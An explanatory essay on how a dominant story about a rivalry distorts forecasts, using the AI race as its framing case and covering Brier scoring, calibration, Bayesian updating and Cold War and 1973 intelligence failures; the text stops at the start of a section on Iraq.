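# Forecasting a rival's behaviour when one story about the rivalry dominates, with the AI race as the main case

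## What a frame is and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting a rival's behaviour means estimating what a competing state, company or armed group will do, usually from incomplete and partly misleading information. Intelligence services, investors, journalists and scholars all do this. Most start from a frame, a simplified story about the rivalry that defines who the actors are, what they want and what counts as winning. The Cold War supplied one for decades. A current example is the race frame, in which the United States and China compete to reach the most powerful AI first and the winner gains lasting dominance.

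### The parts of a frame

Druckman noted in *Implications of Framing Effects* (2001) that researchers on juries, elections, bargaining and foreign policy all work with "frames" but rarely define them in the same way. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines the term for the study of news and political speech. A communicator frames an event by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, which promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character and its remedy. In American news of the Cold War, the problem might be a civil war abroad, the cause communist rebels, the moral judgment "atheistic aggression" and the remedy US support for the other side.

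A forecaster needs a slightly different list of parts, because the story has to yield a prediction. Suppose two neighbouring states, Norland and Sudland, share a strait, and analysts in Norland believe Sudland wants to control it. The actors in their frame are the two governments, each treated as a single mind. Sudland's goal is control and Norland's is free passage. The incentive is that each new warship brings Sudland closer to control, so it builds whenever it can afford to. Winning means having the larger fleet. These parts lead almost directly to the forecast that Sudland will refuse a treaty capping both navies. The frame leaves out any Sudland finance minister who wants to cut the naval budget, and any shipyard owners who want orders whatever happens in the strait. Entman held that such omissions can guide an audience as strongly as what a frame includes.

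A framing effect is a change in people's judgment that comes from how the facts are presented, when the facts themselves stay the same. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same programmes by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none), only 22% chose the certain option, a framing effect of 50 percentage points.

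So a frame can exist without a framing effect, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influences readers. To show that the strait story changes forecasts, a researcher would have to give two groups identical facts about the fleets and tell the story to only one group. If that group also received a new satellite photograph, the researcher could not separate the story's influence from the photograph's.

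Frames also differ from hypotheses. "Sudland will sign no fleet treaty before 1 January 2030" is a hypothesis, since a signature before that date would refute it. The belief that Sudland wants the strait is a frame, since an analyst could easily keep that belief after a signature by adding that Sudland is buying time. In 2002 US intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The frame was that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons. The purpose of the tubes was a testable question with at least two possible answers, and the correct one was conventional rockets. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a large study of how national security officials judge uncertainty, cites the case as a warning against weighing only one hypothesis.

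A formal model is stricter still, because it lists the players, their choices and how each ranks the outcomes, and the analyst derives the behaviour from these. Suppose Norland and Sudland each choose whether to build ships or hold. Each most prefers to build while the other holds, followed by both holding, then both building, and finally holding while the other builds. Building is then the better choice whatever the other does, so both build. If both countries instead rank mutual holding first and keep the rest in the same order, holding becomes the best reply to holding, and restraint can last. The phrase "rivals for the strait" fits both models, although they support opposite forecasts about the treaty. Friedman, Baker and colleagues noted in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that game-theoretic models produce rigorous numerical predictions in some areas of world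 politics, but foreign policy analysts regularly face questions that do not suit such models.

### Why analysts rely on frames

Even careful analysts cannot avoid having frames. Heuer explains why in the chapter "Perception" of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he had written for CIA analysts. People cannot cope with the volume and complexity of the data that reach them unless they already have some idea of what to expect, what matters and what is related to what. Heuer called these expectations a "mind-set", and a frame is the part of a mind-set that concerns one rivalry. He wrote that mind-sets are "neither good nor bad; they are unavoidable", and that analysts achieve objectivity by stating their assumptions openly enough for other people to challenge them.

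Jack Davis, also writing for the CIA, listed the pressures that make analysts rely on their expectations: complex issues, ambiguous evidence, deadlines and superiors who want a prediction. In *Combatting Mind-Set*, he acknowledged that relying on expectations usually works, because most stable countries stay stable, most ruinous economic policies keep doing damage, and most long-surviving leaders avoid disastrous initiatives. It works badly at turning points. CIA analysts missed the sharp rise in the influence of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, in the 1970s and its sharp fall in the 1980s.

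Simplicity is not a fault in itself. Friedman and colleagues point to a large body of research in which subject experts struggle to beat simple algorithms at estimating probabilities. But a good record can mislead. An analyst who believes Sudland is cautious, and so predicts each January that there will be no war that year, will nearly always be right. So will a colleague who makes the same prediction because they believe Sudland is weak, or because they know only that wars are rare. We can't tell these analysts apart unless their forecasts are precise enough to score.

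### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a question with a date, a rule for deciding the answer and a numerical probability. The forecast "Sudland will grow more aggressive" cannot be scored, because no event would settle it.

The small print matters more than one might expect. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the rules of a public forecasting site, distinguish an event "before" a date from a situation "as of" a date. In the first case the question generally closes as soon as the event occurs; in the second it stays open until the day itself. Credible news reports settle most questions, and some questions name a particular data source in advance. Where a statistical agency later revises a figure, the first release counts unless the question specifies otherwise. If the outcome remains in dispute, the organisers may consult outside experts or void the question.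 They also admit to a trade-off: a question narrow enough to leave no doubt may miss the important ways in which an event could unfold. (Wording can tilt the answer toward one story as well, which is a separate problem.)

Professional forecasts often fall short of this standard. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined about six years of reports from a Canadian intelligence unit that, unusually, put numbers on its judgments. Even there, about 20% of the numerical forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to classify clearly, typically because the analyst had not defined the event precisely. Roughly 16% of the unit's forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number.

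Readers can misinterpret a probability expressed in words. Sherman Kent, an early head of estimates at the CIA, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official once asked him what an estimate on Yugoslavia had meant by a "serious possibility" of attack. Kent had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. In a later CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts most often put the phrase at 60% and policy officials at 70%, and only about half the answers in each group fell within ten points of that group's most common answer. Such misunderstandings can do harm. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

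### The Brier score, calibration and base rates

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For N forecasts f with outcomes o,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

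Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that Sudland will reject the treaty by the end of the year, and another gives 60%. If Sudland does not reject it, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. If it does, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster does 0.15 better than the second if Sudland rejects the treaty and 0.45 worse if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% is therefore better than one of 60% only if events of this kind happen more than 75% of the time. Forecasters also expect a worse score if they exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.33 from reporting 90%. Some organisations, such as GJ Open, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2 and a reader has to halve them before comparing them with the scores here.

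This doesn't show that the forecaster who said 90% judged badly. One in ten such forecasts should fail, and this may have been one of them. That is why people look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many statements a 90% probability, about 90% of them turn out to be true.

Security officials do much worse than that when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners on military, political and economic matters. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence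 cancelled its value. Most of the questions were about present facts, though the overconfidence was, if anything, greater on questions about the future.

Mandel and Barnes could score 1,514 forecasts from finished intelligence reports. Unlike the previous group, these analysts were somewhat underconfident, and their Brier score was 0.074. Time and review may explain part of the contrast, but the questions also differed, and that can change a Brier score heavily.

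A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. If neighbours like Norland and Sudland have gone to war in 2 years out of every 100, a forecaster who answers 2% every year can expect a score of about 0.02. That score looks excellent but requires no insight into Sudland. Forecasters must also judge which past cases are comparable. An analyst who sees a contest for the strait will count naval rivalries, while one who sees a budget quarrel may count arms treaties between indebted states.

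Mandel and Barnes separated these ingredients with a standard decomposition:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, with the base rate calculated afterwards from the events in the sample. It equals the score of somebody who forecasts that base rate every time. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not, and miscalibration is the penalty for probabilities that do not match observed frequencies. For the Canadian unit, the score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Nearly all of the analysts' advantage over the base rate came from telling cases apart, and a frame must help forecasters do this to be useful.

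### How much accuracy verbal categories lose

Many foreign policy analysts object that world politics is too complex for numbers this precise, and that the difference between 60% and 70% is meaningless. Friedman and colleagues tested this objection on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers replaced each numerical forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and recalculated the Brier score. They did this with seven categories, which correspond to the official US list of expressions from "remote" to "almost certain"; with three, which correspond to low, moderate and high confidence; and with two, which correspond to phrases like "we judge" that convey only that something is more likely than not.

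| Forecasters | Mean Brier score with numbers | Mean loss, seven official expressions | Mean loss, three confidence levels | Mean loss, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Ordinary forecasters lose very little accuracy when limited to seven well-defined expressions. Coarser language reduces accuracy more, especially for the best forecasters. The huge percentages in the last row can mislead, because they are proportional changes in scores that were often close to zero. Someone who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004. With only two categories, the forecast becomes 75% and the score 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as large but still good. The median loss for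 superforecasters with two categories was 141.7%, which is a safer guide to the typical question.

Rounding did not always reduce accuracy. Among forecasters as a whole, the most extreme probabilities became very slightly more accurate at the median when the researchers rounded them into seven equal categories, as one would expect if some forecasters were too sure of themselves. Forecasters who had more practice, worked in teams or had an hour's training in probability tended to be better at using fine distinctions. Education and numeracy added almost nothing to the prediction of this ability once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy.

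The test probably understates the harm vague language does in practice, because the researchers assigned every category its exact midpoint and no reader could misunderstand a phrase as Kennedy did. The forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results cannot show how finely anyone can usefully divide probabilities about a rivalry that will last ten years.

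## Recognising when one story governs the reading of a rival

Analysts who believe that Sudland wants to control the strait rarely notice that they are relying on a frame. Every week they receive reports of ship movements, speeches and budgets, and most seem to confirm the belief. Since the 1960s, political scientists and intelligence officers have proposed several reasons why a belief about a rival can outlast the evidence for it. These reasons involve both what people notice and how they interpret it.

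### Fitting new evidence to old beliefs

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) sets out fourteen hypotheses about how states misjudge each other's intentions. The first is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, and that those theories largely determine what they notice. They do this more when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. Jervis drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour for their suit. People took longer to recognise a red spade than a normal card, and sometimes mistook it for a normal one at first.

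Knowing about the problem helps only a little. Heuer, who retold this experiment for CIA analysts, added that people got better at identifying the trick cards once they knew about them, but were still slower and less accurate than with normal cards. He also described a series of drawings in which a man gradually changes into a woman. People who start at the male end keep seeing a man in drawings where someone who hadn't seen the earlier ones would see a woman. In another experiment, people watched a blurred photograph slowly come into focus. The blurrier it was at first, and the longer they had looked at it, the sharper it had to be before they could identify it. If the same is true of politics, intelligence analysts are badly placed, because they see a problem early, when the evidence is vaguest.

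Wishful thinking probably explains less of this than people assume. Jervis observed that the US government would have liked to believe North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it expected the opposite and read ambiguous signs as evidence for what it expected. Analysts who pride themselves on their pessimism are therefore no better protected from this mistake.

Contrary evidence is particularly easy to explain away when it arrives in small pieces. Each piece conflicts only slightly with the prevailing view, so an analyst can dismiss it or add an exception. The contradiction would be much clearer if the same evidence arrived all at once.

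### Seeing a hostile master plan

Jervis also proposed that governments see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see the final decision but miss the bargaining that produced it. They therefore construct a rational explanation, even though they know such an explanation could not account for their own government's policies. Suppose Sudland orders four frigates because shipyard owners have lobbied for work, and in the same month one of its local commanders harasses a Norland trawler without instructions. Norland's analysts are likely to see the two events as parts of a single campaign.

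A related hypothesis is that we overestimate our own influence when a rival does what we want, and attribute its behaviour to internal motives when it does something unwelcome. Norland's analysts may credit a quiet summer to Norland's firmness and blame a tense autumn on Sudland's ambition, without considering in either case that Sudland might be afraid of Norland's ships.

Jervis thought that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He based this on his impression, without counting cases, that history contains more false alarms than missed threats. He also warned that correcting the tendency might not serve a government's interests, since wrongly trusting an aggressor may do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race. That is a good argument about how much to arm, but it gives a forecaster no reason to report a probability of 80% when the evidence supports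 30%.

The belief that a rival is hostile can survive friendly behaviour from that rival. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, began from the premise that decision-makers act on their image of a situation rather than on "objective" reality. His work on John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, gave rise to the "inherent bad faith model". Someone who reasons this way presumes that the rival is implacably hostile and ignores any sign to the contrary or treats it as propaganda or weakness. Someone in Norland who reasoned this way would see hostility if Sudland refused talks, but would take an offer of talks as proof that Sudland was running out of money and that Norland should press harder.

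Even in the standard example, Dulles's views were not entirely fixed. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, a history of American reactions to the changes after Stalin's death in 1953, found that Dulles and President Eisenhower altered their perceptions of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956. A three-year delay is long enough to make many forecasts wrong.

Richard Herrmann and three co-authors, in *Images in International Relations* (1997), treated the enemy as a stock image, a set of linked beliefs about a country's strength, motives and way of making decisions, and tested the idea in experiments. Because the beliefs are linked, someone who learns that a country is strong and threatening may also assume, without being told so, that it is united and follows a plan. Both sides of a rivalry can hold such an image. For much of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each saw the other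 as an aggressor that would respond only to strength, and each feared that its own concessions would look like weakness.

### Leaders and agencies trust different signals

People in the same government may disagree about which events reveal a rival's intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) studies this in Britain when it faced Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and in the Carter and second Reagan administrations when they faced the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

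Yarhi-Milo tested two established theories against her own. One is that observers judge a rival by actions that require real sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because a hostile state can make easy gestures as readily as a friendly one. The other is that they judge it by its military strength. Hers, the "selective attention thesis", is that leaders trust vivid personal impressions and whatever fits their own theories, while intelligence agencies trust what they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

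A benign view of a rival can be as hard to change as a hostile one. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia against Somalia in 1978, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the intervention as part of a larger Soviet plan, while Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw it as opportunism. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind, partly because he felt that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed the understanding they had reached in Vienna that June. Vance still thought the Soviets were acting opportunistically and that the invasion was mainly defensive.

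Under Reagan, the difficult evidence pointed the other way. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles and began to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, concluded that Soviet intentions had changed. Reagan also gave great weight to the friendship he formed with Gorbachev at four summits. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until 1987, still wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. Among the possible reasons Yarhi-Milo mentions are that Weinberger had met Soviet leaders less often than Reagan and Shultz had, and that he seems to have considered Gorbachev's commitment to communism more important than anything Gorbachev did.

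The intelligence agencies paid little attention to such acts. In both periods the joint US estimates inferred Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet military strength. At times their reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces and then inferred intentions from those estimates.

Such habits of thought may last for decades. Mastro (2008), in *Cognitions of the Community*, used automated content analysis of declassified US estimates and found that the agencies' core beliefs about world politics were well established and continuous. However, the data strongly supported only two of his six hypotheses, and a stable belief may also be correct.

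Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the officials she studied were right, so a forecaster cannot use her findings to judge which signals predict best. All three of her cases also involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. The cases still give reason to distrust vivid impressions. A personal meeting persuaded Neville Chamberlain in 1938 that Hitler would keep his word, just as later meetings persuaded Reagan that Gorbachev was sincere.

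### When evidence cannot move a belief

A short calculation shows how much damage these habits can do. It uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, which is simplest with odds. A belief with a probability of 80% has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. To revise it, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under another:

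new odds = old odds × P(evidence if hostile) / P(evidence if not hostile)

Suppose an analyst in Norland is 80% sure that Sudland is hostile. Sudland then makes a conciliatory move, such as inviting observers to a naval exercise. The analyst thinks the probability of such a move is 0.5 if Sudland is hostile and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the odds that Sudland is hostile fall from 4 to 2.5, or a belief of 71%. After five such moves in total, all independent, the odds are 4 × 0.625⁵ = 0.38, or a belief of about 28%.

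Now suppose the analyst reasons that a hostile Sudland would obviously make friendly gestures, to lull Norland or because it is short of money, and so raises the first probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The likelihood ratio becomes 1, and the belief stays at 80% after five moves or any other number. Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1, so the gestures now have no diagnostic value.

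| Conciliatory moves so far | Belief in hostility if P(move if hostile) = 0.5 | If 0.7 | If 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 78% | 80% |
| 2 | 61% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 73% | 80% |
| 4 | 38% | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 28% | 67% | 80% |

The middle column is probably closer to ordinary practice. An analyst who explains away most, but not all, of each move still ends at 67%. The error also worsens the analyst's Brier score. If a forecast question depended on whether Sudland was hostile, and the true chance was 28%, someone who answered 28% could expect a score of 0.20, while someone stuck at 80% could expect 0.47, nearly twice as bad as answering 50% to everything.

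The analyst in the last column has made no arithmetic mistake. Yarhi-Milo contrasts officials such as Weinberger with Bayesian reasoners, who would always lose some confidence when they met disconfirming evidence. But Bayes's rule does not determine which evidence is disconfirming. If Weinberger thought that an aggressive Soviet leader was as likely to leave Afghanistan as a peaceful one, applying the rule would not have changed his belief. To challenge him, a colleague would have had to dispute how likely an aggressive leader was to leave.

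Such probabilities can be checked, because the chance that Sudland makes the move and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 1. An analyst who gives a hostile Sudland a 0.8 probability of making the move must also give it a 0.2 probability of not making it. A Sudland that is not hostile has the same 0.2 probability, so a failure to make the move can't count as evidence of hostility either. With the original numbers it could, because the likelihood ratio would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which would raise the belief from 80% to 91%. Someone who dismisses every overture but treats every refusal as evidence of hostility is using 0.8 for the overture and 0.5 for the refusal, which add up to 1.3, and so their belief can rise but never fall.

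Dismissing evidence piece by piece has a similar effect. An analyst might start with the belief at 80% and ignore any event that would change it by less than ten percentage points. The first conciliatory move would lower it by only nine, so the analyst ignores it. The belief is still at 80% when the second move arrives, so the analyst ignores that one too. After five such moves the belief remains at 80%, although together they would justify 28%. Bayes's rule gives the same answer whether the evidence arrives one piece at a time or all at once, so the whole difference comes from the dismissals.

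This calculation assumes that the five moves are independent. If they all follow from one decision, such as a cut to the naval budget, they count for little more than one move, and a belief of around 71% would be reasonable. The same applies to evidence that supports the frame, so five newspaper reports of one threatening speech should be counted as one speech.

A belief is even harder to correct if the right explanation has been given no probability. Suppose Norland's analysts see an 80% chance that Sudland is ordering warships because it wants control of the strait, and a 20% chance that it is ordering them because it fears Norland. Nobody considers that the orders might mainly serve the shipyard owners, so that explanation has a probability of zero. Leaked minutes then show ministers ordering ships to keep the yards open. Even if such minutes are 100 times as probable under the shipyard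 explanation as under the other two, its probability stays at zero, because multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero. If the analysts had given it a 1% chance at the start, the leak would have raised that to about 50%.

Few analysts deliberately give an explanation zero probability. Jervis distinguished between lacking a concept, knowing it but doubting that it describes anything real, and accepting that it is real but not applying it to the actor in question. British and French leaders in the 1930s knew from Napoleon's example that a state could have unlimited ambitions, but did not believe that Germany had them. One precaution is to reserve a few per cent for "some other explanation". This share is difficult to update because it is hard to say how probable any evidence would be under an explanation nobody has thought of. But if an event looks very improbable under every explanation on the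 list, the list is probably incomplete.

### When holding on is reasonable

A stubborn analyst may still be right, and Jervis defended such people at length. Like Heuer, he thought preconceptions were unavoidable, and no theory accounts for all the evidence. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, but he doubted his own observation and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis was reluctant to condemn him, because researchers would get nothing done if they never explained away an odd result. Likewise, someone with good reason to think a government is aggressive is being logical when they distrust its proposals. Jervis thought Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct. Jervis nevertheless thought that scholars and decision-makers err more often by clinging to an established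 view than by abandoning it too readily.

Studying only mistakes can make mind-sets look worse than they are. Manosevitz (2016) made this point about research on intelligence failures in his review of *The Image of the Enemy*, a book of case studies. He cited Richard Kerr, a former acting director of the CIA, whose study of fifty years of the agency's analysis found that the same mind-sets and organisational habits played important roles in successes too.

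Persisting in a belief is reasonable if contrary evidence still weakens the belief. Suppose a second analyst begins 99% sure that Sudland is hostile, because of a long record, and uses the original probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. After five conciliatory moves this analyst is still 90% sure, and so looks more stubborn, judged by conclusions alone, than the first analyst, who never left 80%. But a tenth move would take the second analyst below 50%, while no number of moves would shift the first. Asking both analysts "How many more of these would it take?" quickly shows the difference.

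The 99% also needs checking. Jervis's last hypothesis is that people overlook how often evidence that fits their theory also fits other theories. Before the German invasion of Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships on the move and thought their course confirmed an expected breakout into the Atlantic, although it was equally consistent with an invasion. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should not have raised anyone's confidence. An analyst with a strong belief about Sudland can review the incidents that support it and discard those that would have been just as likely if the belief were false. Any confidence that remains is a legitimate reason to resist new evidence.

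Jervis also advised decision-makers to be suspicious when beliefs with no logical connection all support the same policy. In Finland in 1939, people who thought a Soviet military base would be disastrous also thought Moscow would back down if Finland refused to grant one, while those who thought they could live with a base expected Moscow to fight. Yet how much a base would harm Finland had little to do with whether Moscow was bluffing. The pattern does not prove anyone wrong, and Jervis thought the Finns who favoured concessions were probably correct on both points.

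Deception is the most difficult case. Hostile states do sometimes make friendly gestures to mislead, so a probability of 0.8 may be an honest estimate. It may also reflect how the analyst's own side behaves. Manosevitz recounts that in 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had himself authorised efforts to feed the West false information, rejected genuine intelligence about US and NATO plans as a trick. Pakistani officials dismissed useful intelligence about India in similar circumstances.

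Actions that require a rival to give something up are a better test of its intentions than friendly words, because a deceiver can offer the words without losing anything. Suppose Sudland scraps modern frigates in front of foreign inspectors, and the analyst thinks this is 10% likely if Sudland is hostile and 40% likely if it is not. This would lower the analyst's probability that Sudland is hostile from 80% to 50%. An analyst who objects that Sudland is only buying time should be able to say what Sudland will do with that time, and by when.

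### Writing the story down so that it can fail

Jervis recommended that decision-makers work out, before events occur, what evidence would count for and against their theories, so that they would know what ought to surprise them. The exercise begins with stating the frame in one sentence. "Sudland's government intends to control the strait and will add warships whenever it can afford them" is better than "Sudland is an expansionist power" because it commits the analyst to a specific pattern of behaviour.

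Next comes a list of what the sentence forbids. Few frames rule anything out completely, so in practice the list consists of events that would be unlikely if the frame were true. Beside each event the analyst writes two probabilities, one assuming that the frame is correct and one assuming the best available alternative. (Heuer's matrix method does something similar for several explanations at once.) For an analyst who starts at 80%, the list might look like this:

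| Event by the end of next year | Probability if the frame is true | Probability if it is false | Belief in the frame afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudland's president gives a speech about peace | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% |
| Sudland has a budget surplus and orders warships | 0.9 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Sudland has a budget surplus and orders none | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Sudland scraps modern frigates under inspection | 0.05 | 0.3 | 40% |

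The analyst can drop the speech from the list because it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. The two rows about the surplus cover both possible outcomes of a surplus, so their probabilities add up to 1 in each column. An analyst who would become more confident in an explanation if new orders came must therefore become less confident if none do. The figures are only judgments, but writing them down in advance prevents the analyst from raising 0.1 to 0.4 after a surplus year without orders, when the lack of orders will be easy to explain.

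The exercise is harder than it looks, because most scholars of international relations, as Jervis admitted of himself too, were unsure what naturally followed from their theories. It helps if a different person fills in the column for the alternative, preferably someone who believes it. Jervis wanted governments to cultivate such people, though he acknowledged that this would take resources from other work and increase internal dissension. An unbiased list has to be written before a crisis. Yet people do not ordinarily examine their basic beliefs until they face shocks and unpleasant choices, according to a summary of his later book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

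The clearest warning sign is when an analyst looks for evidence that would count against the frame and concludes that nothing would. The sentence stating the frame may just be too vague, in which case the analyst can rewrite it and try again. But if the sentence is precise and the analyst still has an explanation ready for every possible act, each act has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Future reports about Sudland then cannot weaken or strengthen the belief, however many of them seem to fit.

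## Checking the story against past rivalries

We can compare what analysts believed about past rivals with what those rivals were doing, because archives have since opened, inspectors have searched, or war has broken out. In four well-known cases, a single story about the rivalry led capable people to forecast badly. In two others, the people who assumed the worst about the rival were right.

### The race for a German bomb

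Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and several physicists who later worked on the American atomic bomb were refugees who had studied or taught in Germany. They knew how good their former colleagues were. They saw the situation as a race between two scientific establishments in which Germany had started first, and they forecast that Germany might well have a bomb before the Allies.

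The German army gave up control of its uranium project in 1942 because it had concluded that the project would produce no weapon in time to affect the war. The physicists continued modest reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allied story of the rivalry included German scientists but left out the officials who decided which weapons to fund and wanted quick results. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme. The Americans remained unsure until that November, when a mission following the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

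The decision to build the bomb is easier to defend than the forecast, since in 1941 even a 10% chance of Hitler getting the bomb would have justified heavy spending. But the story drew attention away from the Soviet Union, an ally that was receiving reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the Allied project.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. That December, US analysts wrote in *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the missile had extremely high priority in Moscow and might already be on a "crash" basis. They saw the Soviet Union as racing for the ability to strike the United States, and expected it to acquire a substantial force, defined as 500 missiles, as rapidly as it could. After further test firings from November 1959, another National Intelligence Estimate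 described the development programme as orderly rather than "crash", but forecasts of the number of missiles stayed high.

*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, records what each agency predicted in 1960. The table compares those predictions with a revised estimate from September 1961 and with later findings.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
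|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later findings | 4 | 105–120 (October) |

*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a later US estimate, places the four launchers at a single complex, and the historian Dwayne Day gives the same number in *Of myths and missiles*. So even the lowest forecast from 1960 was more than ten times too high. The agencies disagreed fiercely about the figures but all assumed that Moscow would deploy its first ICBM in large numbers.

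In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, analysts worked out what had happened. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and develop a smaller successor. They had also built 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The analysts had estimated that number correctly, but admitted that Soviet planners wanted more of these weapons than they had supposed. Two years later they still found it hard to understand why Moscow had built so many. The story of a contest with America did little to help them, because the Soviet Union worried so much about its neighbours.

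The frame was only one cause of the mistake. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, Bird and Bird also list Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, Moscow's boasts and the real success of its missile tests. They conclude that the actual gap favoured the United States. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, notes that the alarm also suited the Democrats competing for the presidency in 1960. Better evidence corrected the estimates quickly, at least outside the Air Force. The joint forecast of September 1961 for mid-1963 was about right, although the analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

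The next error was an underestimate. In 1963 US analysts thought Moscow would expand its ICBM force at a moderate pace and was not trying to match American numbers. They forecast 400–700 launchers by mid-1969. According to *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a CIA history, estimates in the 1960s were generally too low because analysts did not recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to equal or overtake the United States.

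### Israel's "conception" in 1973

Israeli military intelligence never doubted that Egypt was hostile, but it believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This "conception" was fairly precise, and reports from inside the Egyptian leadership had supported it. It led analysts to forecast that war was unlikely while Egypt lacked those weapons.

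In October 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under cover of anti-aircraft missiles to break the diplomatic deadlock. The conception left out this motive because it assumed that Egypt would start only a war it could hope to win militarily. On 5 October 1973, the day before the war began, Egyptian and Syrian forces were massed at the front and Soviet families were leaving both countries, but the head of Israeli military intelligence still thought war improbable.

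The analysts had become more confident because they had also judged war unlikely in the spring of 1973, when the army took expensive precautions and no attack came. But a correct forecast of no war was weak evidence that they understood Sadat.

### Iraq and the neighbour that analysts overlooked

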